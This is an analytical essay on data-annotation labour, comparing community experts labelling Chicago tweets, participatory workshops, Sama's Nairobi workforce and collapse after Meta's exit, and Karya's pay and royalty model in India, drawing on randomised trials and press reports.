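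*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes how the university hired two young men who had left gangs. At first the men did not think of their knowledge as expertise, and they left out things they assumed everyone knew. The researchers had them practise with people unfamiliar with gang life, which helped to reveal what needed explaining. One tweet looked like a denial of involvement in a real killing, but the men recognised it as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. An annotator who did not know the lyrics could have labelled a fan's quotation as aggression.

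The researchers then used the men's interpretations to train social work students. Under CASM, a student:

1. writes down a first interpretation of the tweet;
2. looks up unfamiliar words and emojis;
3. examines the author's profile, contacts and any offline events behind the tweet;
4. explains whether the first interpretation still holds.

Two students labelled each tweet. If they disagreed, one of the community experts or a specialist in the research lab chose between their interpretations.

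*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two trained students with two community experts, a young man from the area and an outreach worker. All four labelled 1,851 tweets that contained pictures. The researchers did not tell the experts how to define aggression, because they wanted to learn the experts' own definition.

The students labelled 2.9 and 4.8 per cent of the tweets as aggressive, while the experts labelled 13.4 and 20.3 per cent. Much of the difference involved hand gestures. The students and the experts disagreed about aggression in 19 per cent of all tweets, but in about 42 per cent of those whose pictures showed a hand gesture. The experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows support for the gang, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect.

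Hand gestures did not make the two students disagree more often, so a requester who had hired only students would have had no sign that they were missing something. Hiring more students would probably not have helped.

Local knowledge mattered much more for some categories than for others. When a picture showed a joint and the experts and students disagreed about substance use, the students had almost always applied the label. The two groups' labels for grief were very similar, so the experts were not simply stricter. A project with little money could reserve its community experts for the categories where local knowledge matters most.

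The comparison doesn't prove that the experts were more accurate. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have labelled more tweets as aggressive because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have held back to avoid stereotyping young Black people. The experts also admitted that some of their labels were accidental, and they disagreed with each other about aggression in 13.4 per cent of tweets. With only two people in each group, personal habits could explain part of the difference.

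Frey and colleagues also used the experts' interpretations to build a program that identifies nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in the tweets. It was right 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for a program designed for Twitter in general. The difference suggests that the interpretations helped, but this result has a similar weakness to the previous one. The researchers built the new program specifically for tweets like these, so the comparison doesn't isolate the experts' contribution.

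Better detection could also harm the people whose tweets it covers, because police could use the same software to watch or arrest them. Frey and colleagues therefore decided to share their data and methods with violence prevention groups but not with the police.

The Chicago experts could settle the students' disagreements, so they had more authority over individual labels than the workshop participants did, but less influence over the taxonomy. The researchers used the experts' interpretations to help find 26 themes, then reduced these to aggression, loss and other. Frey and colleagues write that future work should involve community experts in every part of a project.

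### Real influence and token participation

A requester could copy the workshops without giving participants any influence, for example by holding an hour's discussion and then keeping its original taxonomy. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this kind of practice "participation-washing". They distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data, such as the Mechanical Turk workers who labelled ImageNet, already participate through their work, but this gives them no power over the result. Consultation is usually brief and may change nothing. Participation as justice requires a long-term relationship that benefits both sides.

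In *Participation in the age of foundation models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) use "participation as justice" to mean that communities help decide whether and how to build a model. They compare their distinctions between types of participation with Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, which ranks arrangements by how much power citizens gain.

The feminicide workshops gave participants substantial but incomplete influence. The project lasted most of a year, grew out of an existing network and invited people to question whether it needed AI. Some worried that AI would make news stories more alike or introduce false information. One hoped that producing the data would teach people enough about reporting to make the AI system unnecessary. Participants also changed the taxonomy, but the researchers wrote its first draft, turned the discussions into revised versions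 and set the pay.

This much influence over training data seems to be unusual. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) examined 131 AI projects with documented participation. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model. Mushkani searched mainly English and German sources, so the collection probably misses many projects elsewhere.

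Sloane and colleagues argue that participation conflicts with the way technology companies grow. A company makes more money if it can sell the same product in new places at little extra cost, but a taxonomy that suits Mexico may need another round of discussion in Egypt. Gao and colleagues had this problem when they held separate workshops in Spanish and English, which doubled the organising work, and they were still discussing whether they could manage a Portuguese one. They estimate that a task that might take a week on a platform could take months when organised this way.

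### The missing comparison with ordinary annotation

Gao and colleagues give good evidence that participants improved the taxonomy, since they describe particular gaps in it and how participants filled them. They did not compare their labels with those of ordinary annotators, and their evidence doesn't show that the final labels are more accurate or would train a better model.

A fair test would give the same articles to three groups: workshop participants, paid annotators using the revised taxonomy, and paid annotators using the original one. Journalists and activists from each country could then judge the labels without knowing who produced them. If paid annotators using the revised taxonomy did as well as participants, a requester could hold workshops to write the categories and hire almost anyone to apply them. If they did worse, the annotators would need local knowledge too.

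Such a test would also need to allow for disagreement among the judges. Gao and colleagues question whether annotators must always reach a consensus and suggest recording their reasons and how confident they are.

Unlike most data workers, the participants were activists, journalists and academics who already cared about the subject. All of those surveyed gave learning about feminist AI as a main reason for joining. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that shared feminist commitments reduced conflict. A group that disagreed about whether the news treats women unfairly might never have agreed on a taxonomy.

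Someone who relies on annotation work to pay the rent would find it harder to attend an unpaid workshop, and might hesitate to criticise a client who could end the contract. But paid annotators can help design categories, as staff at the Argentine firm Alamo did when they created their own labels for vehicles. To go further, an employer could count discussion as working time, tell annotators the pay in advance and protect those who challenge the instructions.

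## Sama in Nairobi, 2008 to 2026

Unlike the people in the feminicide workshops, workers at Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Kenya and Uganda, depended on their pay from annotation. Sama deliberately hired poor people because its founder believed that data work could lift them out of poverty. A randomised trial found that the chance of a job there raised incomes considerably. But in 2026 Sama lost its contract with Meta, made more than a thousand people redundant and began to liquidate its assets.

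### Janah's plan

Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource, from a Sanskrit word for "equal". Outsourcing had made a few businessmen very rich, and she wanted to use it to get money to the poor. According to *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), she thought a secure job at a living wage would do more for people than expensive aid programmes. This approach became known as impact sourcing, which means deliberately outsourcing work to people from poor or excluded groups, with development as a stated aim.

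Data labelling suited the plan because it took little training. Sama's course for new recruits lasted ten days, so someone from a Nairobi slum with a school certificate and good English could start work within weeks. Treating knowledge as interchangeable helped the workers in this way, since a task that required a degree would have excluded most of them. But it also made them easy to replace, because a client could buy the same work from newly trained people in many other countries.

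The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, helped Janah develop the idea and partly funded it. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) puts the foundation's grants to Samasource in Kenya at about $1.6 million between 2009 and 2015. In 2013 the foundation also pledged nearly $100 million to a wider programme for digital jobs in Africa. Vota, who writes about technology in development and once promoted this kind of work, describes the theory as a ladder in which workers would learn skills at Samasource, leave for better jobs within two years and make room for others.

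Clients cared less about the social mission than the funders did. Some told researchers that it was "the cherry on top". Samasource, still a non-profit in 2017, said that year that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. By 2019 it had become a company and raised $14.8 million from investors. Janah died in 2020, and the company raised another $70 million in 2021.

Muldoon and colleagues argue that investors' expectations were likely to conflict with the mission. They cite an estimate that late-stage investors look for returns of at least 20 per cent a year over about six years, enough to roughly triple their money. A firm that sells labelling in a competitive market can't easily produce such returns while paying more than its rivals. But the investors in Sama's second round included a pension fund and a development fund, and senior managers said both would accept lower margins and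 wait longer.

### The randomised trial

Sama said that people's earnings rose 3.6-fold on average when they joined. That figure alone doesn't show how much difference Sama made, because many applicants were young and out of work, and their incomes would probably have risen anyway. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) compared randomly assigned groups of applicants. In the group that Sama neither trained nor hired, average earnings rose from 3,686 to 13,440 Kenyan shillings a month in about two and a half years, also a 3.6-fold increase.

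The trial ran from 2016 to 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. It enrolled 1,115 people aged 18 to 35 who had applied for the ten-day course. The researchers put them into three groups:

- 281 people got no place on the course and could not apply again for at least a year;
- 286 took the course but could not apply for a job at Sama afterwards;
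- 548 took the course and also got a referral to Sama, though they still had to pass its interviews.

The referral group is about twice as large as the others because Sama received a big client order. For three months, it needed so many staff that it insisted that everyone who took the course be eligible for a job.

Interviewers phoned the participants about 16 months after enrolment and again about 14 months later. The table gives the results of the second round of calls. The first column of figures shows the untrained group's averages, and the other two add the estimated effect of each programme.

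| About 2.5 years after enrolment | No course | Course only | Course and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (Kenyan shillings) | 13,440 | 15,474 | 18,413 |
| Unemployed | 29.6% | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | 28.0 | 33.4 |
| Working in digital or outsourced office jobs | 10.7% | 15.7% | 48.8% |

People with the course and a referral earned 37 per cent more than the untrained group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The earnings gain was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. None of the differences in the table between the course-only group and the untrained group was statistically significant.

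These averages include people Sama never hired. Only about half of the referral group ever worked there, so if the whole gain went to them, a job at Sama raised their earnings by about 10,000 shillings a month, roughly three quarters of the untrained group's average earnings.

Part of the gain came from the pandemic, when Sama's staff could work from home while the untrained group's income fell sharply. But about four fifths of participants gave their final interview before Kenya's first restrictions, and their results were similar. The later interviews are also more reliable than the earlier ones, in which the response rate was about 30 percentage points lower for the referral group because many were busy at work.

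### Why the job mattered more than the course

Both trained groups took the same course, and their quiz scores did not differ significantly, though few people's scores were available. If other employers had valued the skills, the course-only group should have found digital work elsewhere, but few of them did. After 16 months, the course-only group earned less than the untrained group on one of Atkin and colleagues' two measures, apparently because some were holding out for a technical job.

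Atkin and colleagues conclude that the course raised people's hopes without giving them a way to fulfil them. They first suspected that people were waiting for a job at Sama, because staff had told the course-only group they could apply there after about a year. If so, earnings should have recovered among people interviewed later, but they were even lower. Men eventually took other work and recovered. Women in the course-only group still had slightly worse results than untrained women at the end, though the differences were small and uncertain.

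Members of the referral group whom Sama never hired earned about the same as the untrained group, which also suggests that access to the job, rather than the training, raised earnings. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because Sama chose whom to hire.

"No gain from training alone" slightly overstates the result. The estimated gain of 2,033 shillings has a standard error of 1,744, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 1,400 to a gain of about 5,500. The difference in monthly earnings between the two trained groups was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.08), though the difference in unemployment was clearer (p = 0.01). The trial also had no group that got a referral without the course, so it can't show whether the course was necessary. Perhaps new staff could have learned the work during their first fortnight on the job.

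For a charity, teaching annotation is a poor way to help people unless an employer is ready to hire them. The number of jobs depended on orders from clients abroad. The results also come partly from a hiring boom, and a referral would have helped much less in a year when Sama had few vacancies.

Atkin and colleagues measured earnings, work, savings and life satisfaction, but not label quality or how managers treated workers. The trial also could not establish whether jobs at Sama led to better ones. Members of the referral group who had worked at Sama and left earned about 8,200 shillings more than the untrained group, which suggests that other employers valued the experience. But people often leave a job because they have found a better one, and those who left during the trial did so one at a time. Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when more than a thousand people with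 the same skills start looking for work in the same city in the same month.

### Conditions in the delivery centres

In April and May 2023, Muldoon and colleagues visited two of Sama's centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, for Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on pay and conditions. Sama had invited them and arranged most of the 46 interviews with workers and managers. That could have made the results too favourable, so the researchers also interviewed current and former workers found without the company's help.

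They report that Sama was among the better employers in its industry. One manager estimated that it paid 10 to 15 per cent above the market rate, and some workers had paid off debts or gone back to study. Of the people Sama hired in Nairobi under its impact programme in early 2023, 70 per cent had previously lived on less than $1.90 a day.

But basic pay sometimes fell short of the living wage that Sama said it paid. Sama's own staff calculated that wage at 27,469 shillings a month for Kenya in 2022. One worker's payslip showed 23,805 shillings, and another worker said newcomers started on 20,000. A manager replied that everyone reached the living wage once bonuses and benefits were included. Even 20,000 shillings was well above the 13,440 that the trial's untrained group averaged, although that average included people without work, and prices had risen since the trial.

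Supporters and critics of Sama could describe its wage differently. Atkin and colleagues call the pay generous, at about $301 a month with benefits, or 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. That is $1.52 an hour for a month of 22 nine-hour shifts.

Job security was worse than pay. Senior managers said most employees had yearly contracts, but most workers the researchers met had contracts of one or three months, and some had contracts of a week. When a project shrank, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay for another project, sometimes for months. Software recorded whether each worker was productive, idle or in the bathroom. Workers who missed their targets sometimes stayed an extra hour or came in on Saturday without pay.

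Few workers could risk objecting. Managers said that at any time about 40,000 people had applied for a job, 2,000 had finished the course and 1,000 were on the bench. Sama had between 2,000 and 4,000 employees in East Africa, so there were at least ten applicants per employee. Hiring people with few other options therefore also made workers easy to replace and afraid of losing their jobs. One worker said a typical answer to complaints of fatigue was "if the client pulls out you are out of a job".

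The trial had found the largest gains among women, but some women were harmed in ways that a survey of earnings would not measure. Interviewees described managers who offered jobs in return for sex, and others who benched pregnant workers shortly before their due date to avoid paying maternity leave. One worker knew of five to seven such cases among her friends. The interviews can't establish how common either practice was, but workers at more than one centre described the demands for sex as widespread.

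Business considerations also affected whom Sama hired. In Gulu, almost everyone the researchers interviewed had a bachelor's degree, and managers said graduates learned the work faster. Workers also seemed less able to move on to better jobs. Janah wrote in 2017 that workers often stayed only a little more than a year, but by 2023 managers said many stayed more than five, because better jobs were scarce. Workers disagreed about whether the skills were useful elsewhere. Several thought only other annotation firms would want them, while many valued the experience of office work and giving presentations.

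After seeing these findings, Sama raised basic pay to the living wage, made 12-month contracts standard, stopped using screen-monitoring software, and introduced measures against unpaid overtime and sexual harassment. Its Fairwork score rose from 0 to 5 out of 10 between August and December 2023. Muldoon and colleagues confirmed the changes with some workers. The changes show that public scrutiny could improve conditions even in a market where clients buy mainly on price and quality.

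The 12-month contracts also moved some risk from the workers to Sama. When a client left, a firm that used one-month contracts could let them run out. Sama would instead have to find other work for people, keep paying them or make them redundant. Employment usually works this way, but an outsourcing firm can afford it only if its clients commit for a similar period or pay enough to cover the gaps.

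### Facebook moderation and the OpenAI contract

Sama's best-known legal dispute concerns its Facebook content moderators, not its annotators. Daniel Motaung, one of the moderators, led an attempt to form a union in 2019, and Sama dismissed him. According to a TIME report that Vota summarises, Sama wrote in the dismissal letter that he had put the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

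Both accounts could be partly true. The letter suggests that Sama was worried about losing a client, but it doesn't show whether Motaung mistreated anyone. Settling that question would take testimony from the colleagues involved.

Motaung sued in May 2022 over working conditions, including the shocking material moderators had to watch. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* ("Opaque deals between Nairobi and big tech"), report that Kenya's president was told of the dispute. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023. By then Sama had announced that it would stop doing moderation and cut about 200 jobs. More than 150 workers agreed to form a union that year, and Kenyan annotators later founded the Data Labelers Association.

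Sama's work for OpenAI was annotation, but it exposed people to similar material. Workers in Nairobi labelled graphic descriptions of sex and violence for ChatGPT's safety systems, and some reported lasting psychological trauma. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, dates the case to November 2021.

Sama dropped the OpenAI work in early 2022. Vota, citing TIME's reporting, writes that most of the roughly three dozen people on it moved to lower-paid projects and the rest lost their jobs. Ending the contract protected workers from further harm, but they bore part of the financial cost. An employer could limit the loss for transferred workers by guaranteeing their previous pay for some months, and could include that cost in the price it quotes the client.

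### How Meta left

Meta had first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, with about 1,500 people on the work. Sama kept doing it after giving up moderation. The work included checking what users recorded with Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant.

In February 2026, reports appeared that the glasses were sending intimate recordings to Sama's staff in Kenya. Workers said they had seen nudity, sex, bank cards and people using the bathroom. Some of the people in the recordings did not know they were being filmed, and filters meant to hide faces sometimes failed. The AI Incident Database records that lawsuits and regulatory inquiries followed. Meta paused the work in March and then ended the contract. According to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, Meta said Sama did not meet its standards.

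Meta may have had good reasons for this judgement, but it has not said publicly which standards Sama failed to meet. The workers had not designed the glasses or decided what the glasses would send them. They described a privacy problem that affected Meta's customers, and within two months they had lost the work. Even if Meta ended the contract for an unrelated reason, other annotators are likely to conclude that they can lose their jobs for speaking up.

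On 16 April 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work there, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026) reports that the workers had six days' notice. Nzomo (2026), in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*, describes the contract as covering both moderation and annotation, although Sama had announced its exit from moderation three years earlier.

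Less than seven months later, on 9 November, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. The company had written to its creditors and cited lawsuits.

### Why Sama collapsed

Sama's explanation to its creditors is plausible but hard to check. Lawsuits cost money to defend, and unresolved claims can put off investors, lenders and buyers. But Sama had operated for almost four years while Motaung's case was pending, and the Kenyan court had still not ruled on either case in February 2026. The company has not published its legal costs. Its managers also had a reason to blame the lawsuits rather than their own decision to rely so heavily on one client.

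That reliance is the best-supported explanation for the redundancies, which followed directly from Meta's decision. If Sama still had 2,000 to 4,000 employees in East Africa, as it did in 2023, the notices covered 28 to 55 per cent of them. Vota argues that neither the Rockefeller Foundation nor the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, considered this risk when backing impact sourcing.

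Losing one client can ruin a firm that still has others. Suppose a labelling firm earns 100 a month, spends 70 on annotators and 25 on offices, managers and interest, and makes a profit of 5. It then loses a client that supplied 40 of its income. If it cuts its annotators in proportion, its wage bill falls from 70 to 42, but its other costs stay at 25, so it earns 60 and spends 67. To survive, it must close offices or find new clients quickly, and publicity about leaked recordings and lawsuits would make new clients harder to find. Sama has not published the accounts that would show whether something like this happened to it.

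Falling demand for routine labelling could also have contributed. Sama specialised in images and video, while developers have been spending more on experts who write and assess answers. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology company, argues on its blog that the largest AI developers can now afford to do labelling themselves, and treats Meta's break with Sama as an early example. Meta did not give this as its reason, though a developer would have a clear motive to keep private recordings inside the company. The work may instead have gone to another supplier, perhaps Scale AI, in which Meta has invested.

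Meta's departure probably caused the crisis, and the lawsuits may have made it harder for Sama to recover. Falling demand is the weakest of the three explanations, because it is based on a general trend and not on anything known about Sama's orders. It would be stronger if there were evidence that Sama's other clients were also buying less before April 2026.

The trial's results still hold despite Sama's failure, because the people it hired earned more while the work lasted. But funders should also conclude that a programme that raises incomes through one employer can lose most of its benefit through a single decision if that employer depends heavily on one buyer. A funder could have asked Sama to limit the share of its revenue that came from any one client, or to set money aside for severance pay.

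### Who can still be held liable

Two cases against Meta and its partners were before the Kenyan court in 2026, one brought by Motaung and one by more than 180 people. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists allegations including human trafficking, unfair dismissal, union busting and violations of privacy and dignity. Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed the rulings without setting a new date, which also delayed any trial. The petitioners said they might ask Kenya's Chief Justice to intervene.

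A judgment against Sama may now be worth little. When a company is liquidated, its creditors generally share whatever its assets raise, and some are paid before others. The moderators' chances of compensation therefore depend largely on whether the court holds Meta responsible.

As Otieno and colleagues explain, the 43 moderators who sued in 2023 argue that Meta is liable for their working conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled some aspects of it. The obvious objection is that Sama hired, paid and managed them from day to day. If benefiting from the work were enough, almost any company that buys a service could be liable for the working conditions of its supplier's staff, so the argument about control is likely to matter more.

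Research on Sama's annotators shows why a client's control is difficult to establish. Many managers told Muldoon and colleagues that they enforced strict discipline because they believed clients would demand it. A client can therefore influence conditions without giving orders. Written targets, software required by the client or instructions about individual workers would be much stronger evidence of control. Muldoon and colleagues favour laws that make buyers check conditions at their suppliers, rather than leaving the matter to disputes over control.

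Neither case covers the people who lost their jobs in April 2026. If Sama still owes any of them notice or severance pay, they will have to claim it from what remains of the company.

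## Karya's higher pay and royalties in India

Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, pays people across India to do a few hours of data work on their own phones, mostly recording, transcribing or translating in their own languages. Sama, by contrast, gave poor people jobs, then made more than a thousand of them redundant when one client left. Karya says it pays at least $5 an hour, many times the minimum wage, and passes the money on to the workers whenever it resells their data.

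Manu Chopra and Vivek Seshadri began Karya as a project at Microsoft Research in 2017. On an early visit to a data company in Mumbai, Chopra met annotators who earned ₹30 an hour, about 40 cents. He told TIME in 2023 that the data they produced sold for at least ten times as much. Sama also started as a non-profit but later took money from investors. Karya's founders have less to gain from cutting pay, because their American non-profit controls an Indian company that sells the data and is legally bound to donate its profits to a sister non-profit. By 2023 Karya had refused four offers of content moderation work.

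### How a task reaches a phone

If a company such as Google wants recordings of Kannada, a language with about 60 million speakers but little text or audio online, Karya splits the order into thousands of short tasks and chooses who gets them. In an early pilot, it offered the work to the first 100 people who answered a message in a village WhatsApp group. All of them were men, and most had the same surname, Chopra says in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025). In response, Karya asked local charities to find the people who need the money most and give them access codes, with a target of at least 60 per cent women. By January 2026, women made up 58.1 per cent of the workforce, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025).

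The worker opens an Android app that lists tasks in a chat-like layout. In a basic task, she reads sentences aloud and submits the recordings. Other workers, called validators, check them, and Karya pays her through her bank account. She needs no English or training for this task, but she must read her own language and have access to a smartphone. Some newer work is harder, such as judging chatbots' answers in Indian languages.

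### What an hour pays

Karya pays a basic rate of about ₹450 ($5) an hour for reading aloud, which it describes as nearly 20 times the minimum wage. NDTV reported in February 2026 that subtitling pays $10 an hour and the most technical language work up to $25. TIME's reporter found workers earning the basic rate in two villages in the state of Karnataka. Chandrika, a teacher, had earned ₹2,570 for around six hours of reading, roughly what she kept from a month's teaching after bus fares. She expected a 50 per cent bonus once validators approved the recordings.

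Karya's pay advantage is smaller when measured against other work than against the minimum wage. Kanakaraj, a student in the same area, sometimes earned ₹350 a day in the fields, or ₹44 an hour over eight hours, so Karya paid about ten times what he could otherwise earn. The advantage over other data work is smaller still. Business Today's *₹250 an hour to train AI* (2026) describes Indians who earn a little over half of Karya's basic rate by filming themselves cooking, sewing or folding clothes to train robots.

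Karya pays by the task, so hourly pay also depends on a worker's speed. The villagers had each made 1,287 recordings in about six hours, which works out at 17 seconds and ₹2 per recording before the bonus. In a randomised trial in West Bengal, women using Karya's app took about 29 seconds per task and earned at most ₹1 for each, or ₹125 an hour. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) explain in *Bringing Work Home* that Karya set this rate and paid its other workers the same for the same work. The rate roughly matched the wages that employers in India advertised for annotators.

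The trial's first jobs began in 2022, and Karya may have raised its rates since. But even at the villagers' rate of ₹2 per recording, someone working at the pace of the women in the trial would have earned about ₹250 an hour before any bonus. Karya can only reliably promise $5 an hour if it checks how long slower workers take and adjusts the pay per task.

Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher and unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, told TIME that Karya's relatively high pay improves its data, and that she typically finds errors in less than 1 per cent of it. Pay may help, but the error rate may also be low because people rarely make mistakes when reading their own language aloud, and because validators reject many of the mistakes that remain.

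### Many workers, small sums

To spread the work widely, Karya told workers in 2023 that they could earn no more than $1,500 through the app, about a year's average income in India, before making way for someone else. None of its 30,000 workers had reached that limit. The villagers TIME met had finished every task available to them in six hours and earned just under $50, including the bonus.

By July 2026 Karya had signed up more than 200,000 workers and paid them $4.42 million in wages, according to its website. That is an average of $22 each since the organisation began, or less than four and a half hours' work at $5 an hour. In 2023 the average was about $27. Some people who signed up may never have done a task, so the average for those who did is probably higher. Karya profiles two workers who had earned far more, a validator with $3,000 and another worker with $2,762, so it evidently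 hasn't held everyone to the $1,500 limit.

Karya reports that it raised workers' annual incomes by an average of 25.8 per cent in the 2025–26 financial year, compared with what they said they earned before. The Mulago Foundation, which funds Karya, puts the average gain at about $21, or 5 per cent of household income, in its assessment *Karya*, updated in April 2026. Both could be right, because Karya's figure covers only the worker's own income, and 72 per cent of workers had none before they joined. Mulago's figure is a better measure of what the money does for a family, but 5 per cent may still be too high. Households in the West Bengal trial had about $142 a month, so a one-off gain of $21 would add only about 1 per cent to a year's income.

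### Royalties and open data

In Chopra's example of how the royalties work, Google pays Karya $100 for a dataset. Karya gives $75 to the workers and uses $25 to cover its costs. (Mulago puts the workers' share at about 70 per cent, and an undated page on Karya's website puts it at 81 per cent for the previous financial year.) Microsoft then buys a copy of the dataset for another $100. Karya has already covered its costs, so it gives the whole second payment to the workers, divided according to the hours they worked.

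Karya can pay royalties only if the first buyer lets it sell the data again. A company might pay ten times as much for exclusive rights, but Chopra says hardly any yet ask for them with Indian languages. He expects more demand for exclusive data as projects become more specialised. Workers would get no royalties on that data, so they would lose income unless Karya passed on enough of the higher price to compensate.

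Karya has probably paid some royalties, though the only evidence is its own statement. Chopra told TIME in 2023 that Karya had distributed $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers, or about $29 each. None of the workers the reporter met had received royalties, but they had only just started. Karya's 2025 report and its July 2026 figures include totals for wages but not for royalties, so it is unclear whether resales have grown along with the organisation.

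Karya also gives some of its data away. About 48,000 people, more than a third of everyone who had joined Karya by January 2026, recorded Indian dialects for Project Vaani, which ended in 2025. Karya has made the collection open source, which helps people who want to build speech tools for these communities. The speakers earned wages, but the dataset won't produce royalties because anyone can download it for free.

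Chopra says that workers own the data "in principle", but he describes only a right to the money from later sales. Karya finds the buyers and handles the sales. A worker who objected to a particular buyer would also need the right to refuse the sale.

### The West Bengal trial

The best outside evidence about work on Karya's app is about flexibility. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar recruited 1,670 women in and around Kolkata who were not in paid work. Sixty-nine per cent had never had a paid job, and only 36 per cent said they would have the final say over whether to take one. The researchers didn't mention work while recruiting, so they reached women who were not looking for it.

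They offered 1,250 of the women a month of part-time speech recording, worth up to ₹4,000, and offered the other 420 nothing. The work was the same, but they randomly varied the conditions. Some women could have their children beside them, while others earned nothing for any recording in which a validator heard a child. The offices were close to the women's homes and had only female staff. The group sizes in the table come from J-PAL's *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India*.

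| Job offered | Women | Started work |
|---|---|---|
| At home, any hours, with children nearby | 208 | 48% |
| At home, fixed hours, with children nearby | 208 | 46% |
| At home, any hours, without children nearby | 209 | 29% |
| At home, fixed hours, without children nearby | 210 | 29% |
| At a local office, without children | 415 | 15% |

Letting women work from home doubled the share who started work, and letting them look after children while working raised that share by more than another 50%. Letting them choose their own hours made no significant difference. These women could set aside three hours a day for paid work, but many could not leave their home or children to do it.

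Working at home also reduced speed and accuracy. After the women had accepted or refused their offers, the researchers unexpectedly let half of those with less flexible offers switch to the most flexible job. Among women who had agreed to work in the office, those allowed to work at home were 20 per cent slower and 4 per cent less accurate. They worked in shorter stretches, probably because of interruptions, and people made more mistakes at the start of each stretch. Karya paid only for good recordings, so the women bore most of this loss.

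Two to three months later, the researchers made everyone a second random offer, which could be data work or a craft such as sewing masks. Women whose first offer had been more flexible than their second were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to start the second job than women who had received no first offer, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The gain was 7 points among women who had never worked for pay. For second jobs in an office, it was 8 points, while 19 per cent of women without a first offer started such jobs.

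Ho, Jalota and Karandikar think that working changed some women's views about whether women should have jobs, because those with the most traditional views shifted most. But they acknowledge that the women may just have learned to trust this employer. If so, a month of recording at home for Karya might not make women more willing to work in another company's office.

Pay seems to matter much less than flexibility. In a related experiment by Jalota and Ho in Mumbai, raising monthly pay from ₹5,000 to ₹24,000 increased take-up by only 32 per cent. This gives a value of about 0.2 for e, the measure that Dube and colleagues estimated for Mechanical Turk. A company could therefore find people to work from home for low pay. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar suggest that employers could pay home workers less to make up for their slower work. A profit-seeking rival thus has little reason to match Karya's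 pay, on the same evidence that supports Karya's way of organising work.

Karya has overstated the trial's results. Karya's *2024 End of the Year Report* (2024) attributes the tripled take-up to its "high wages and work flexibility", but the researchers offered every woman the same piece rate, which was ordinary for annotation in India. Karya's website describes the result as a tripling in women's take-up of "formal jobs", although the jobs were a month of part-time piecework. Mulago says the trial made workers 18 percentage points more likely to apply for formal jobs, whereas the paper's headline result for later work is a 5-point increase in starting another temporary job in the same study. The trial did not test royalties or a higher rate, and it followed the women for only a few months.

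### Donors, buyers and the supply of work

In 2023, grants paid the salaries of all 24 of Karya's full-time staff. Chopra said in 2025 that Karya breaks even on each client project and uses donations to expand or to do work that no company will buy. The Gates Foundation's first grant of $2.1 million and a later $1 million from Google's charitable arm together equal 70 per cent of all the wages Karya had paid workers by July 2026.

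Google and Microsoft are both major clients of Karya, and their charitable arms also fund it. If either company changed strategy, Karya could lose a customer and a donor at once. Losing a client would hurt Karya's workers less than it hurt Sama's, since few of Karya's workers rely on it for most of their income. They would lose supplementary income, while the staff who find the work and run the app would be at greater risk.

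Chopra told TIME that there was a shortage of work, not workers, and in 2026 Mulago still doubted whether there was enough digital work for the tens of millions of Indians who might want it. Karya now puts more emphasis on keeping people in work. According to its website, its top 1 per cent of earners have continuous access to tasks and move on to better-paid ones, but do not differ from the rest in education. In 2026 it planned to provide a steady supply of tasks to 5,000 of its most vulnerable workers, aiming to raise their incomes by at least 40 per cent. This seems a better use of limited work than giving another 100,000 people an afternoon's work each, but it would still provide regular income to only about one in 40 of Karya's workers.

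### Whether a language gives its speakers bargaining power

Workers' knowledge is much less interchangeable in Karya's language work than in most annotation. A client who needs Kannada can't use a Hindi speaker, however little they charge. But any of the tens of millions of literate Kannada speakers can read a sentence aloud, so workers are plentiful even though Kannada training data is scarce. Developers also want many different voices. After a few hours of recordings from one person, a first recording from someone new is worth more to them, so Karya's clients have a good technical reason to keep switching to new workers.

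Speakers of small languages are harder to replace, but fewer companies want their language skills. Chopra says work in tribal languages attracts too little commercial interest and depends on donations. For Bhili, which has about ten million speakers, Karya worked with a district administration and more than 400 native speakers. Those speakers could have delayed the project by refusing to take part, but they could hardly have found another buyer. Validators and chatbot evaluators are in a stronger position because their work requires practice as well as knowledge of a language.

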